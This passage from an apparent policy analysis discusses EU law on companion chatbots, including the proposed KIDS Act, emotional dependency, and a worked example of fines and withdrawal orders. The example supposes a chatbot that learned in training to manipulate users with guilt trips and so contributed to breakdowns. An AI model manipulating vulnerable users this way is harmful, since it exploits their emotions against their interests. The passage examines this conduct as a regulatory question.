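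Legislators did not write either ban with companion chatbots in mind. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, note that the EU has no legal framework specific to them, and Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre, a think tank, argues that existing regulation is insufficient. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would cover companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

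This test would suit the companion chatbot better than Article 5 does. Authorities would not have to argue about purpose, and could look at a pattern of conversations in which no single message seems harmful. But Roeingh points out that the proposal does not expressly address model training, where the chatbot learned its behaviour. Roeingh adds that nobody has a clear way to tell when attachment becomes dependency. The proposal also would not protect lonely adults.

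If the company has safeguards, whether it broke the law depends on how strictly the authority reads the text. The four remaining victims suffered significant harm, and if the chatbot's manipulation caused it, the company broke the law on a literal reading. On the Commission's reading it probably did not, because it tested for the problem, stopped rewarding manipulation and declined only a measure whose cost was out of proportion to the harm it would have prevented. In practice the authority might never notice, because 64 breakdowns instead of 60 would look like chance. It would have to find the manipulation in the conversations.

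The complaints would change this assessment too. If relatives keep reporting the same guilt trips after the company has taken its precautions, those precautions are evidently not enough, and the manipulation is harder to call incidental. The company would then have to reassess the system, even on the Commission's reading.

If each of the million users pays $100 a year, the company's turnover is $100 million. Seven per cent of that is $7 million, so the maximum fine is €35 million unless the company counts as small or medium-sized. Ignoring the exchange rate, a company that expected any fine to be the maximum would find its $15 million of precautions worth buying if the chance of being fined exceeded about 43%. Few companies would put the chance that high, since no fines are on record yet. An order to withdraw the chatbot may worry them more, because it would stop the entire $100 million in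 annual turnover, and an authority could justify it without showing that anyone at the company was to blame.
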